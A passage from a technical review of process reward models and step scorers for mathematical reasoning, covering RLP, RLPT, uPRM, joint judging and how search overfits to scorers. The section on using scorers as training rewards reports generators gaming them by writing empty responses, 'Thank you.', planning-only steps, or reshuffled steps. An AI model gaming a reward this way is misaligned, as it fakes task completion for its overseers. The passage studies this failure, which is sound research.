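The training task makes this likely. A passage from elsewhere in a book is usually about as true as the real continuation, so the encoder can tell them apart by checking whether the names, subject and order of events fit the prefix, but not by checking facts. In the clips problem, "48 / 2 = 24 clips in May" and "48 × 2 = 96 clips in May" both refer to the right things at the right point, and this training does little to make a scorer rate the correct one higher. Model-written continuations do contain false statements, but their repetition and other peculiarities of style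 are probably easier to detect.

The false continuations in the training data strongly affect what the encoder learns. The table shows the percentage of the time each scorer rated the real continuation higher on Wikipedia text. Random choice would give 50. The three RankGen versions were all trained on books.

| Scorer | Against a passage from the same article | Against model-written text |
|---|---|---|
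| Probability under GPT-2 XL | 63.3 | 31.5 |
| RankGen, trained against other passages | 92.7 | 59.7 |
| RankGen, trained against model-written text | 68.3 | 89.2 |
| RankGen, trained against both | 92.3 | 74.9 |

People chose correctly 91 per cent of the time in the test with passages from the same article. GPT-2 XL usually gave a higher probability to model-written text than to the real continuation, which is another reason to be careful about using plain probability as a score.

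A scorer of reasoning steps would need wrong continuations that still fit the prefix. GRACE paired such continuations with correct ones, but it needed correct reference solutions to make the pairs. Another approach, which doesn't need reference solutions, is to take text that is probably true and damage it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this with image captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They trained a small scorer, attached to a frozen vision-language model, to rate a web caption above an altered copy, and used labelled data only to choose which layer of the model to read. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scorer matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. However, two scorers trained on different halves of the data tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

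The same method could be used to change "24 clips" to "34 clips" in a worked solution from the web. A scorer would learn something about validity from this change as long as the original was right. But a randomly altered number may be much easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes, such as doubling where the problem calls for halving.

### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a language model to write a short thought after every token of a document. A small added network, the mixing head, decides how far the prediction with the thought should replace the prediction without it. The reward for a thought $T$ is

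$$r(T) = \log p(x_{\text{next}} \mid x_{\text{before}}, T) - \log \bar{p}(x_{\text{next}})$$

where $x_{\text{next}}$ is the next few real tokens and $\bar{p}$ is their average probability over several thoughts sampled at the same place. Training makes the better thoughts more likely. The researchers ignored negative rewards because this made training more stable.

Unlike the model that wrote RATIONALYST's training rationales, this model sees only the text so far, so it can anticipate the next words only by guessing, not by copying them. Some of the most useful thoughts were such guesses. In one mathematical text, after the words "The first of these tends to", the model generated a thought about being "the more difficult", and the real text continued with "trickiest for students".

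The experiments started with Mistral 7B and trained it on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. Without any training on the test tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, where it had to answer directly. Training on the more general C4 collection gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 per cent. The thoughts hardly helped on most tokens, and the improvement was concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict.

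The thoughts also take a lot of compute to generate. With a 16-token thought at every token, the length used for C4, a 25-token step would need 400 tokens of thought. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages until it can predict the next token without writing thoughts at run time.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model reasons at length and then states the next token, or several, and the reward is 1 if all of them match the real text and 0 otherwise. Because many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, they used a small model to find uncertain positions and trained mainly on those. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics solutions, their 14-billion-parameter model was right 23.8 per cent of the time after reasoning. The starting model was right 20.4 per cent of the time with ordinary prediction and 1.4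 per cent when it reasoned first.

### RLP's reward

*RLP*, published by NVIDIA researchers and colleagues in October 2025, replaces the match with a difference in log-probability. At position $t$ the model writes a thought $c$, and the reward, with the difference written as the logarithm of a ratio, is

$$r(c) = \log \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

The model being trained, $p$, computes the probability of the real next token after the thought. The baseline, $p_{\text{base}}$, is a copy of the model that computes the same token's probability without the thought. After each training step, the copy's parameters become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the current model's.

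Suppose the next number in the text is "24", the number of clips sold in May, and the baseline gives it a probability of 0.30. A thought that halves 48 raises that probability to 0.60, for a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, while a thought about adding the months lowers it to 0.15, for a reward of −0.69.

Taking the logarithm matters most for improbable tokens. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that, for questions with known answers, the probability of the right answer equals the average reward from sampling answers and scoring each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the reward is the probability itself, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only 0.01, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4. RLP's logarithmic reward rises by 0.69 in both cases.

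The baseline does less than the formula suggests. RLP samples $G$ thoughts at each position and updates the model using

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group. The baseline is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels. If it had been 0.90 in the example, both rewards would have been negative (−0.41 and −1.79), but the difference between them, and therefore the update, would have been the same. As written, the algorithm encourages the best thought in the group even when every thought makes the token harder to predict. The comparison that drives training is between thoughts, much as in Quiet-STaR. The paper credits the lagging copy with stabilising training, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

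The table gives average accuracy (%) on mathematics and science benchmarks. "Further training" means fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Same model, ordinary prediction on RLP's text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Same model, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
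| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Same model, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The larger model's gain shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8 after further training. Much of what it learned from RLP was probably how to use knowledge it already had, which the later training would have taught it anyway. On the science benchmarks, the fully trained model scored 66.9 without RLP and 64.8 with it, averaged over four sampled runs.

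More computation doesn't explain the gain on the smaller model. In another experiment, RLP on 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset averaged 43.4 per cent, while ordinary prediction with the same computation, on 6 billion tokens, averaged 38.0. RLP on web data averaged 42.1, but these data were question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages, which are closer to worked problems than most web text is. RLP also beat RPT by 1.7 points when both trained on the same tokens, and by 7.2 with equal computation.

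Long thoughts seem to be essential. The average was 11.5 per cent when the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens and 42.2 per cent when the limit was 2,048. Writing a thought that long for every token would be impractical, and the researchers chose one random token per document.

### Predicting the next sentence

A single token is a small and often arbitrary target. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLPT, a method in which the model reasons and then predicts a whole sentence. In one version of the task the model sees only the preceding text, and in the other it also sees the sentence after the missing one.

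Few predictions match the real sentence word for word, so a second language model scores each prediction 1 if it has the same meaning as the start of the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't. An earlier version required the prediction to have the same meaning as exactly one sentence. This worked poorly because sentences contain very different amounts of information, and the model often predicted several at once.

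The judge compares the prediction with the real continuation and does not have to decide whether either is true. If the real text continues with "She sold 24 clips in May", the prediction "Half of 48 is 24, so that is the May figure" should earn 1. The prediction "She sold 48 clips in April" would earn 0 even though it is true, as would a valid step towards the answer by a different route. If the document contains a mistake, the model earns a reward for repeating it.

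Before RLPT, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on instruction-following data so that it could do the task. RLPT then raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6 to 27.2 on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. For the mathematics experiments, they added selected question-and-answer data to the web text, so web text alone may not account for the AIME result. Here too, later training reduced the advantage. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the AIME scores were 29.9 with RLPT and 27.6 without it. The July 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports gains for the 8-billion-parameter model of 4.6 per cent from RLPT itself and 3.4 per cent after further training.

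### Reward models for whole responses

Unlabelled text can also help train a general reward model, which rates complete responses by how much people would like them. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write two different responses to the same input, with no indication of which was better, and then trained it on human preferences. It chose the preferred response in 85.1 per cent of pairs on RewardBench, compared with 80.0 for a similar model trained only on the preferences and 74.1 for a conventional one that outputs a number. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) added written reasons to the training data. They trained a separate model on 40,500 human explanations of preferences and used it to write reasons for a million labelled pairs. In each of three further rounds, the reward model labelled 500,000 new pairs, the separate model wrote reasons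 for those labels, and the reward model was trained on the result. It scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2 and 76.0 for two baselines. Part of this gain may come from the written reasons rather than the unlabelled pairs. Both systems still depend on preference labels, and neither was trained to score single reasoning steps.

### Training the scorer or the generator

Quiet-STaR, RPT, RLP and RLPT change the generator's weights. The trained generator can then solve a problem without a second model and without sampling several candidates for each step. RLPT uses its judge only during training. The generator may write longer reasoning, but it doesn't have to stop after every sentence to be scored.

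The disadvantage is that only that one model improves. Someone with a different generator has to repeat the training, which is impossible without access to that generator's weights. In principle, a separate scorer can rate steps from any generator that returns text. But scorers trained on older models' solutions did poorly on Qwen3-8B's long reasoning, so a scorer may not stay useful much longer than the generator it was trained on.

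A model trained with RLP could perhaps serve as a scorer too. It would write a thought for another generator's prefix and then compute the probability of each candidate step. RATIONALYST works in almost the same way, and an RLP scorer would have the same bias towards common phrasing and plausible mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested an RLP model in this role. Lee and colleagues turned a change in log-probability into labels for a separate scorer, but only for problems with known answers.

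Training the generator currently has better support than training a scorer, provided one controls the generator's weights and plans to keep using it. RLP and RLPT improved several recent models on difficult benchmarks, while the published tests of RATIONALYST cover one model from 2024. A scorer makes more sense when the generator is fixed or when several generators have to share one scorer. The two approaches can also be combined, since a generator trained on running text can still propose several steps for a scorer to rank. No published test seems to have compared them directly by training a scorer and a generator on the same documents and giving them equal computation at run time.

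## Training a scorer from a model's own judgements

A language model can also mark worked solutions without known answers, and a step scorer can learn from its marks. Gadetsky and colleagues, at the Swiss institute EPFL, published such a method in May 2026 and called the resulting scorer an unsupervised process reward model, or uPRM. They took the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels and used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the judge and the starting point for the scorer.

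### Plus and minus marks

The judge doesn't write a verdict. The program puts a plus or minus mark after each step and reads the probability that the judge gives to that mark. Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, rescaled to add up to one. The score for a first error at step $j$ then has the same form as in supervised training:

$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+ + \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log p_j^-$$

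As before, $T$ is the number of steps and $j = T+1$ means no error.

Suppose Natalia's clips cost 3 dollars each and a solution has three steps: "May: 48 / 2 = 24 clips", "48 + 24 = 82 clips" and "82 × 3 = 246 dollars". The second step's sum is wrong. If the probabilities of a plus after the three steps are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60 (invented for this example), the scores are as follows.

| First error | Marks | Score | Probability |
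|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | log 0.05 = −3.00 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | + − | log 0.95 + log 0.70 = −0.41 | 0.67 |
| Step 3 | + + − | log 0.95 + log 0.30 + log 0.40 = −2.17 | 0.11 |
| None | + + + | log 0.95 + log 0.30 + log 0.60 = −1.77 | 0.17 |

The second step gets the highest score, as it should. The third step has a fairly high chance of a plus because its multiplication is correct and the judge's input already includes a plus after the false sum.

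### Judging many solutions together

Gadetsky and colleagues try to beat the baseline of choosing the highest-scoring position for each solution separately. Their method joins several marked solutions into one long text, so the judge reads the earlier solutions and their marks before scoring the next. The joint score is the average of these scores. Earlier marks serve as examples, and a set of marks scores well if each mark is easy to predict from the ones before it.

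Suppose two solutions double a number that the problem says to halve. The mistake is obvious in the first solution, and the judge gives a minus a probability of 0.9. The second solution is worded more confusingly, and on its own the judge would give a minus a probability of only 0.4, so it would miss the mistake. Seeing the first solution marked with a minus might raise the second's probability of a minus to 0.75, and seeing the first marked with a plus might lower it to 0.15.

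| First solution | Second solution | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| − | − | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |
| − | + | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 |
| + | + | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
| + | − | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 |

The best joint marking catches both mistakes, because the clear case has settled the doubtful one.

Each batch holds 80 steps (about 13 solutions), the most that fitted in memory. Gadetsky and colleagues fixed the number of steps rather than solutions so that every batch would contain the same number of judgements.

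Joint scoring also rewards marks that are predictable only because they repeat a pattern. If ten solutions in a row have a minus after their first step, the judge will probably predict a minus after the first step of the eleventh, whatever that step contains. The researchers found two such degenerate answers in early experiments. One marked every first step as wrong, and the other marked every solution as free of errors.

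Their correction limits how many solutions in a batch can have one of these two extreme marks. Solution $n$, with $T_n$ steps, has a weight $W_n = 1 + \log\sqrt{T_n + 1}$. The program adds up the weights of the solutions with extreme marks and subtracts a penalty if the sum exceeds 75 per cent of the batch's total weight:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{extreme}} W_n - 0.75\sum_{n=1}^{N} W_n\Big)$$

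With 13 solutions of six steps each, every weight is 1.97. Nine extreme marks incur no penalty, ten reduce the joint score by 0.04, and thirteen reduce it by 0.49. Other limits gave similar results. The rule assumes that so many extreme marks are unlikely to be correct, but a batch of easy problems might have twelve faultless solutions out of thirteen, and the rule would then penalize correct marks.

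Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and giving everything the same label also scores well on this measure. They prevent this with simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one question can't both be right. Such a rule depends less on the mix of data, but it needs several answers to the same question and doesn't apply directly to single steps.

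### Training the scorer

The scorer is the judge with a small set of added weights, plus a small network that turns its internal activations after each step into a probability that the step is correct. For each solution $\tau_n$, these probabilities define a distribution $p_\theta(j \mid \tau_n)$ over the position of the first error. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{j_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_n)}\big[S(j_1, \dots, j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_n)\big)$$

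where $S$ is the corrected joint score. In each round, the scorer reads the solutions one at a time and draws a position for each. The original judge then scores the whole set of positions, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A position gets credit for its own marks and also for making the marks on later solutions easier to predict.

The entropy $H$ is highest when the scorer spreads its probability evenly over all positions, so this term discourages it from concentrating on a few positions too early. With a single solution and no correction, the best distribution is proportional to $\exp(S(j)/\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the judge's own distribution. In the three-step example, the scorer would learn to give the second step a probability of 0.67 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.38 at $\gamma = 3$. The second step stays the most probable at every value of $\gamma$, which suggests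 that training on solutions judged separately would mostly copy the judge. Any larger change has to come from judging solutions together.

With full batches, $\gamma = 1$ gave the highest joint scores, but the entropy fell almost to zero by step 400 of 1,000. Gadetsky and colleagues suspect that a scorer with such low entropy would fit quirks of the joint score. At $\gamma = 9$, the scorer's outputs stayed close to uniform and it learned little. They chose $\gamma = 3$ from the training curves, which requires no labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for supervised training on the same solutions. The finished scorer reads one solution at a time, so joint judging adds no computation during a search.

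### Finding errors and choosing answers

On ProcessBench, uPRM did much better than the same model judging each solution separately. The last two columns show how often uPRM found exactly where the first error occurred in a faulty solution, and how often it passed a correct one.

| Problems | Judge alone (F1) | uPRM (F1) | First errors found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
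| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44 | 89 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41 | 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35 | 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34 | 48 |

The gains are large, but the scorer still isn't good at finding errors. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it reports an error in more than half of the correct solutions. Its average F1 is 48.4, compared with 53.0 for FreePRM, which learns from final answers, and 73.5 for the scorer that Zhang and colleagues released.

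Other methods without labels have done better. In *ScalePRM*, a model writes 16 checks of each solution. The researchers take a majority vote on every step, then train a scorer on one check that agrees with the vote throughout. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the checks and was also the starting point for the scorer, as in uPRM, the average F1 was 65.1. With one check per solution it was 61.8, so most of the advantage over uPRM seems to come from letting the model reason in writing before it gives a verdict. However, the two projects used different training solutions, and writing a million checks takes far more computation than reading probabilities.

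Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a supervised version of uPRM, using the same architecture and solutions but with the human labels. In best-of-8 on three mathematics benchmarks, uPRM averaged 60.1 per cent and the supervised version 60.0, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1. All ten scorers in the comparison averaged between 60.0 and 60.8, including the implicit PRM, which is poor at finding errors, and Zhang and colleagues' scorer, which is very good at it. Because the test can't separate those two, it can't show that uPRM matches a scorer trained on human labels. The comparison also leaves out majority voting and random choice, so it's unclear how much any of the scorers helped.

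Guided search gave clearer results. The researchers used DVTS, which runs several independent greedy searches, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Its largest lead over majority voting was 6.9 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator and 4.4 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator. It also beat best-of-N with these models, by 2.8 and 1.5 points respectively. With larger generators, DVTS made accuracy worse, and majority voting was hard to beat.

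The scorer was about ten or more times the size of the small generators, and the comparison with voting doesn't count the scorer's computation. The Llama generator's average rose from 14.6 per cent with one solution to 31.7 per cent with 256, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator reached 57.6 per cent with the same scorer and only eight solutions.

### The scorer as a training reward

A step scorer can also train a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes solutions, the scorer's numbers serve as rewards, and training makes highly rewarded text more likely. This tests the scorer much harder than a search does, because the generator can learn to write text it would almost never have produced before.

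Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stop Summation* how badly this can go wrong. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. They replaced the sum with the minimum, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. In the invented example below, the third step contains the error.

| Step | Reward | Sum from here on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
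| Let's set out what we know. | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| We need the May figure. | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| May: 48 × 2 = 96 clips. | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 48 + 96 = 144 clips. | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the sum of the step scores, the two planning steps earn credit even though the solution fails, and a third planning step would earn more. Cheng and colleagues saw generators trained this way learn to plan without ever solving the problem, and training collapsed by training step 25. With the minimum step score, training lasted until training step 270, when the generator began to write "Thank you." or nothing. The scorer gave these responses high scores because it reads from left to right, so its rating of a step can't depend on whether anything follows.

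Gadetsky and colleagues used this minimum rule to train three Qwen2.5 models with uPRM and with its supervised counterpart. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three benchmarks. "Known answers" means rewarding only a correct final answer, and the mixed versions add that reward on a tenth of the problems.

| Generator | Known answers | Twin | Twin, mixed | uPRM | uPRM, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
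| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed | Collapsed | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed | 47.2 | 48.6 | 48.2 |

For runs that later failed, the figures come from the last model saved before the failure. With the twin, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations and the 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed after several hundred. With uPRM, both models completed all 532 iterations with no sign of exploitation. Mixing in known answers didn't reliably help, and the smallest model exploited the twin sooner when they were included. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had got their best and most stable results from such a mixture.

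The twin may be unusually fragile for a supervised scorer. Cheng and colleagues also trained a scorer on PRM800K, and it lasted more than five times as long on the same generator. They used half the learning rate, which probably explains some of the difference. But uPRM survived at the higher rate, so its advantage looks real.

On Qwen2.5-7B, uPRM also failed, after about 100 iterations. Generators trained with the twin wrote empty or nearly empty responses, which the twin scored at about 0.65. The generator trained with uPRM wrote a single correct step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that there are two cases and gave both equations but did not solve them, and uPRM scored this response at 0.99.

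That score is reasonable as a judgement of correctness, since the step is true. The problem is using correctness as the whole reward. The minimum rule makes this worse, because each further step is another chance of a low score, and a generator can avoid that risk by stopping early.

To find out why the two scorers failed differently, the researchers trained a third one. They used ordinary supervised training, as for the twin, but with labels that uPRM had produced. When Qwen2.5-7B trained with this scorer, the empty responses disappeared. The model instead learned to put a complete solution into one long step, which also avoids step-by-step checking but does answer the question. The researchers conclude that the pattern of labels matters more than the training procedure. The experiment supports this, but it involved only one generator and doesn't identify what in the labels makes the difference.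 The difference is puzzling because both sets of labels cover the same solutions, which presumably contain few empty steps.

Scorers that write out their checks can fail in other ways. In *ScalePRM*, generators appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the scorer checked that problem and gave full marks. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the generators split simple operations into many tiny steps. When another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, they merged all the steps into one.

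All of uPRM's training results come from Qwen2.5 models, which is a reason for caution. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models don't. Gadetsky and colleagues report no run with random rewards. *ScalePRM* includes one on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy stayed flat, so the effect doesn't appear in every setup.

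### Can a model teach itself?

An obvious objection is that a model can't learn from its own judgements anything that it doesn't already know. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, make a precise version of this argument about generators that train on their own confidence or their own majority votes. Suppose a generator gives its favourite answer with probability $p$, and training rewards that answer. If $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the generator to its earlier behaviour, the best response to the reward is to raise the probability to

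$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80, then 0.92, and approaches 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, changed its most likely answer from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident. In larger runs, accuracy rose at first and then fell under every reward of this kind that was tested.

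uPRM avoids one part of this problem because its judge never changes. The scorer can't make a mistake more convincing to the judge by repeating it. *ScalePRM* has a useful comparison here. Rewarding a generator for agreeing with its own majority answer collapsed after 150 steps, when the generator had learned to write the same wrong answer every time, whereas a fixed scorer trained on majority votes continued to work.

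The ProcessBench results also answer the simplest form of the objection. Judging the solutions together recovered some of what the judge could tell about them but hadn't used in its separate verdicts. If a model recognises a mistake in one solution but misses it in another, it can, in effect, use the first judgement to correct the second.

Joint judging can remove scattered mistakes, but it can't remove one that the judge makes everywhere, and may well strengthen it. Suppose the judge believes, as in the example of the coat's price, that equal percentage rises and cuts cancel out. Marking that claim correct in every solution is just as consistent as marking it wrong in every solution, and the judge finds it more probable. In the example with two solutions, if the probability of the first minus were 0.1 instead of 0.9, two pluses would be the best marking, and the error would spread from the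 clear case to the doubtful one.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem would lead it to that rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) finds that similar existing methods also do significantly worse when some other feature, such as political leaning, stands out more than truth, or when the training set is unbalanced. Gadetsky and colleagues tested uPRM only on mathematics, which is a favourable case because correctness is probably the most noticeable thing about a worked solution.

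The gains from reinforcement learning are weaker evidence of self-teaching, because the scorer had 14 billion parameters and the generators had at most 7 billion. The generators could have learned from capabilities that the larger model already had.

### What "unsupervised" covers

uPRM uses no step labels and no known answers, which is a stricter standard than FreePRM or the implicit PRM meets. It still depends on earlier human work. The judge is an instruction-tuned model, and its prompt tells it to act as a strict judge of mathematical reasoning. Gadetsky and colleagues state that its training included no labels for the correctness of steps, but this doesn't exclude other kinds of supervision. Instruction tuning seems to matter for this kind of task. When He and colleagues had models grade their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, an instruction-tuned model improved with either of two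 grading prompts, while its base version improved with only one.

The solutions aren't a random sample either. OpenAI favoured convincing wrong solutions for PRM800K, which it identified using known answers and a scorer trained on human labels. This selection probably suits uPRM, which penalises batches in which nearly every solution is faultless. The uPRM researchers haven't tested the method on solutions that weren't selected this way.

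## How search overfits to the scorer

A generator trained against a scorer can learn to write nearly empty text that the scorer rates highly. Search can also exploit a scorer, even though it doesn't change the generator, because it compares many candidate steps and keeps those with the highest scores. A step may score highly because it is good or because the scorer has overrated it, and the more candidates the search compares, the more likely it is that at least one is badly overrated.

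### Picking the highest of many scores

Suppose a round has one good candidate, and each bad candidate has an independent 5 per cent chance of outscoring it. With eight bad candidates, at least one outscores the good one 34 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.95^8$). With 32, this happens 81 per cent of the time. A scorer that ranks 95 per cent of pairs correctly can still pick a bad candidate in most rounds.

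The search is also more likely to lose the correct path in longer solutions. If it has a 5 per cent chance of losing the path in each round, it keeps the path through a ten-step solution about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

In practice the errors aren't independent. All the bad candidates are compared with the same good one, so if the scorer underrates it, each of them is more likely to outscore it. Suppose every score has a normally distributed error of the same size, and the gap in quality again gives each bad candidate a 5 per cent chance of outscoring the good one. At least one then does so 22 per cent of the time with eight bad candidates and 41 per cent of the time with 32.

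Bad candidates also tend to resemble one another. In the clips problem, eight bad candidates might all be wordings of "48 × 2 = 96", and a scorer that misses the mistake in one will probably miss it in the others. In the extreme case, either all eight outscore the good step or none do. A greedy search then fails 5 per cent of the time, however many wordings there are.

A beam doesn't help when the scorer makes the same error on every bad step. A search that keeps four prefixes loses the good step only when at least four of the eight bad ones outscore it. This happens about 0.04 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, but 5 per cent of the time if they are identical. Running the search again doesn't help much either, because the scorer will probably make the same mistake on the same problem.

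### When extra candidates do harm

A scorer can fail often and still do better than random choice. With one good candidate and 32 bad ones, a random choice would be wrong 97 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the scorer in the first example.

Sampling more candidates usually adds good ones too. Suppose the generator writes a good step 20 per cent of the time, and good steps score on average one standard deviation of the scorer's error above bad ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the top-scoring step is good rises from 20 per cent with one candidate to 47 per cent with eight and 63 per cent with 32. The chance keeps rising with more candidates because, under these assumptions, a higher top score is more likely to belong to a good step.

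A wider search lowers accuracy only if bad steps are over-represented among the very highest scores. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates have a fault that always makes the scorer rate them above all others. At least one of these candidates appears in 8 per cent of rounds with eight candidates, 28 per cent with 32 and 92 per cent with 256. A wide search would therefore usually choose a faulty step, even if the scorer ranked all other steps perfectly.

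Random error can therefore explain why a search gains less than it should. If accuracy falls as the search gets wider, the scorer probably has a systematic weakness.

### A lower limit on the failure rate

In August 2026, Joo and Klabjan proved a lower limit on how often a greedy search goes wrong. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. The scorer's rating of a prefix $\tau$ with $t$ steps is

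$$\hat{V}(\tau) = V(\tau) + \beta_t(\tau) + \varepsilon_t(\tau)$$

where $V$ is the true value, $\beta_t$ is a fixed bias of at most $B_t$ in either direction, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. They assume that the noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. They also assume that $B_t$ and $\sigma_t$ never grow with depth, since early steps are the hardest to judge.

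Take a round with $N^\star$ viable candidates and $N^-$ non-viable ones, with at least one of each. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise, with bias included. For any number $\lambda$, the probability that the search picks a non-viable candidate is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

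where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The proof sets a cut-off $\lambda$ above the best viable candidate's noise-free score. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable candidate stays under the cut-off. The bracket is a lower bound on the chance that noise lifts at least one non-viable candidate over it. If both happen, the search chooses wrongly. The result holds for every $\lambda$, so the $\lambda$ that maximizes the expression gives the strongest guarantee.

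In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, $\Gamma$ is about $2.33\,\sigma_t$. The theorem gives a failure rate of at least 9 per cent with eight non-viable candidates and at least 21 per cent with 32. The exact rates are about twice as high, at 22 and 41 per cent. In this argument, a beam of four fails only if at least four non-viable candidates pass the cut-off, so the lower bound with 32 non-viable candidates falls from 21 to 7 per cent.

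Over a whole solution, the risks multiply. Let $\delta_t$ be a lower limit on the failure rate in round $t$, including the chance that the generator proposes no viable step at all. The probability that a greedy search stays on a viable path for $T$ rounds is then at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\delta_t)$$

With $\delta_t$ at 9 per cent in each of ten rounds, at most 39 per cent of searches stay viable.

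Joo and Klabjan write in their abstract that non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. But they assume that noise shrinks with depth, which implies that, other things being equal, the risk in a single round is greatest at the start and only the accumulated risk grows. The proofs of these results don't use that assumption.

The definition of a viable prefix is also awkward because, taken literally, it includes almost every prefix. A continuation could correct an earlier mistake by starting again. The assumption that one bad choice is fatal therefore suits generators that rarely correct themselves better than it suits recent reasoning models. The theorem also does not cover correlated noise. Joo and Klabjan use a second model for errors shared by similar prefixes, which leads to their remedy, maximin search.

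Their own tests of ordinary guided search gave mixed results. They compared a step-level beam search with best-of-N in 16 settings, using two generators, four mathematics benchmarks and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. The beam search won in five settings, tied in two and lost in nine. With the Phi-3.5 generator, it won in none of the four settings with a budget of 16 and in all four with a budget of 64, so larger budgets don't always favour best-of-N. Half of the settings used competition sets of only 30 problems.

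### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a much more regular pattern. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of scorer: a value model trained on final answers to forecast success, and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. Their beam search kept b prefixes, sampled eight continuations of each, and ended with b finished solutions. They compared the coverage of these solutions with that of b solutions sampled independently.

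The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. A positive number means the search did better.

| Scorer | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
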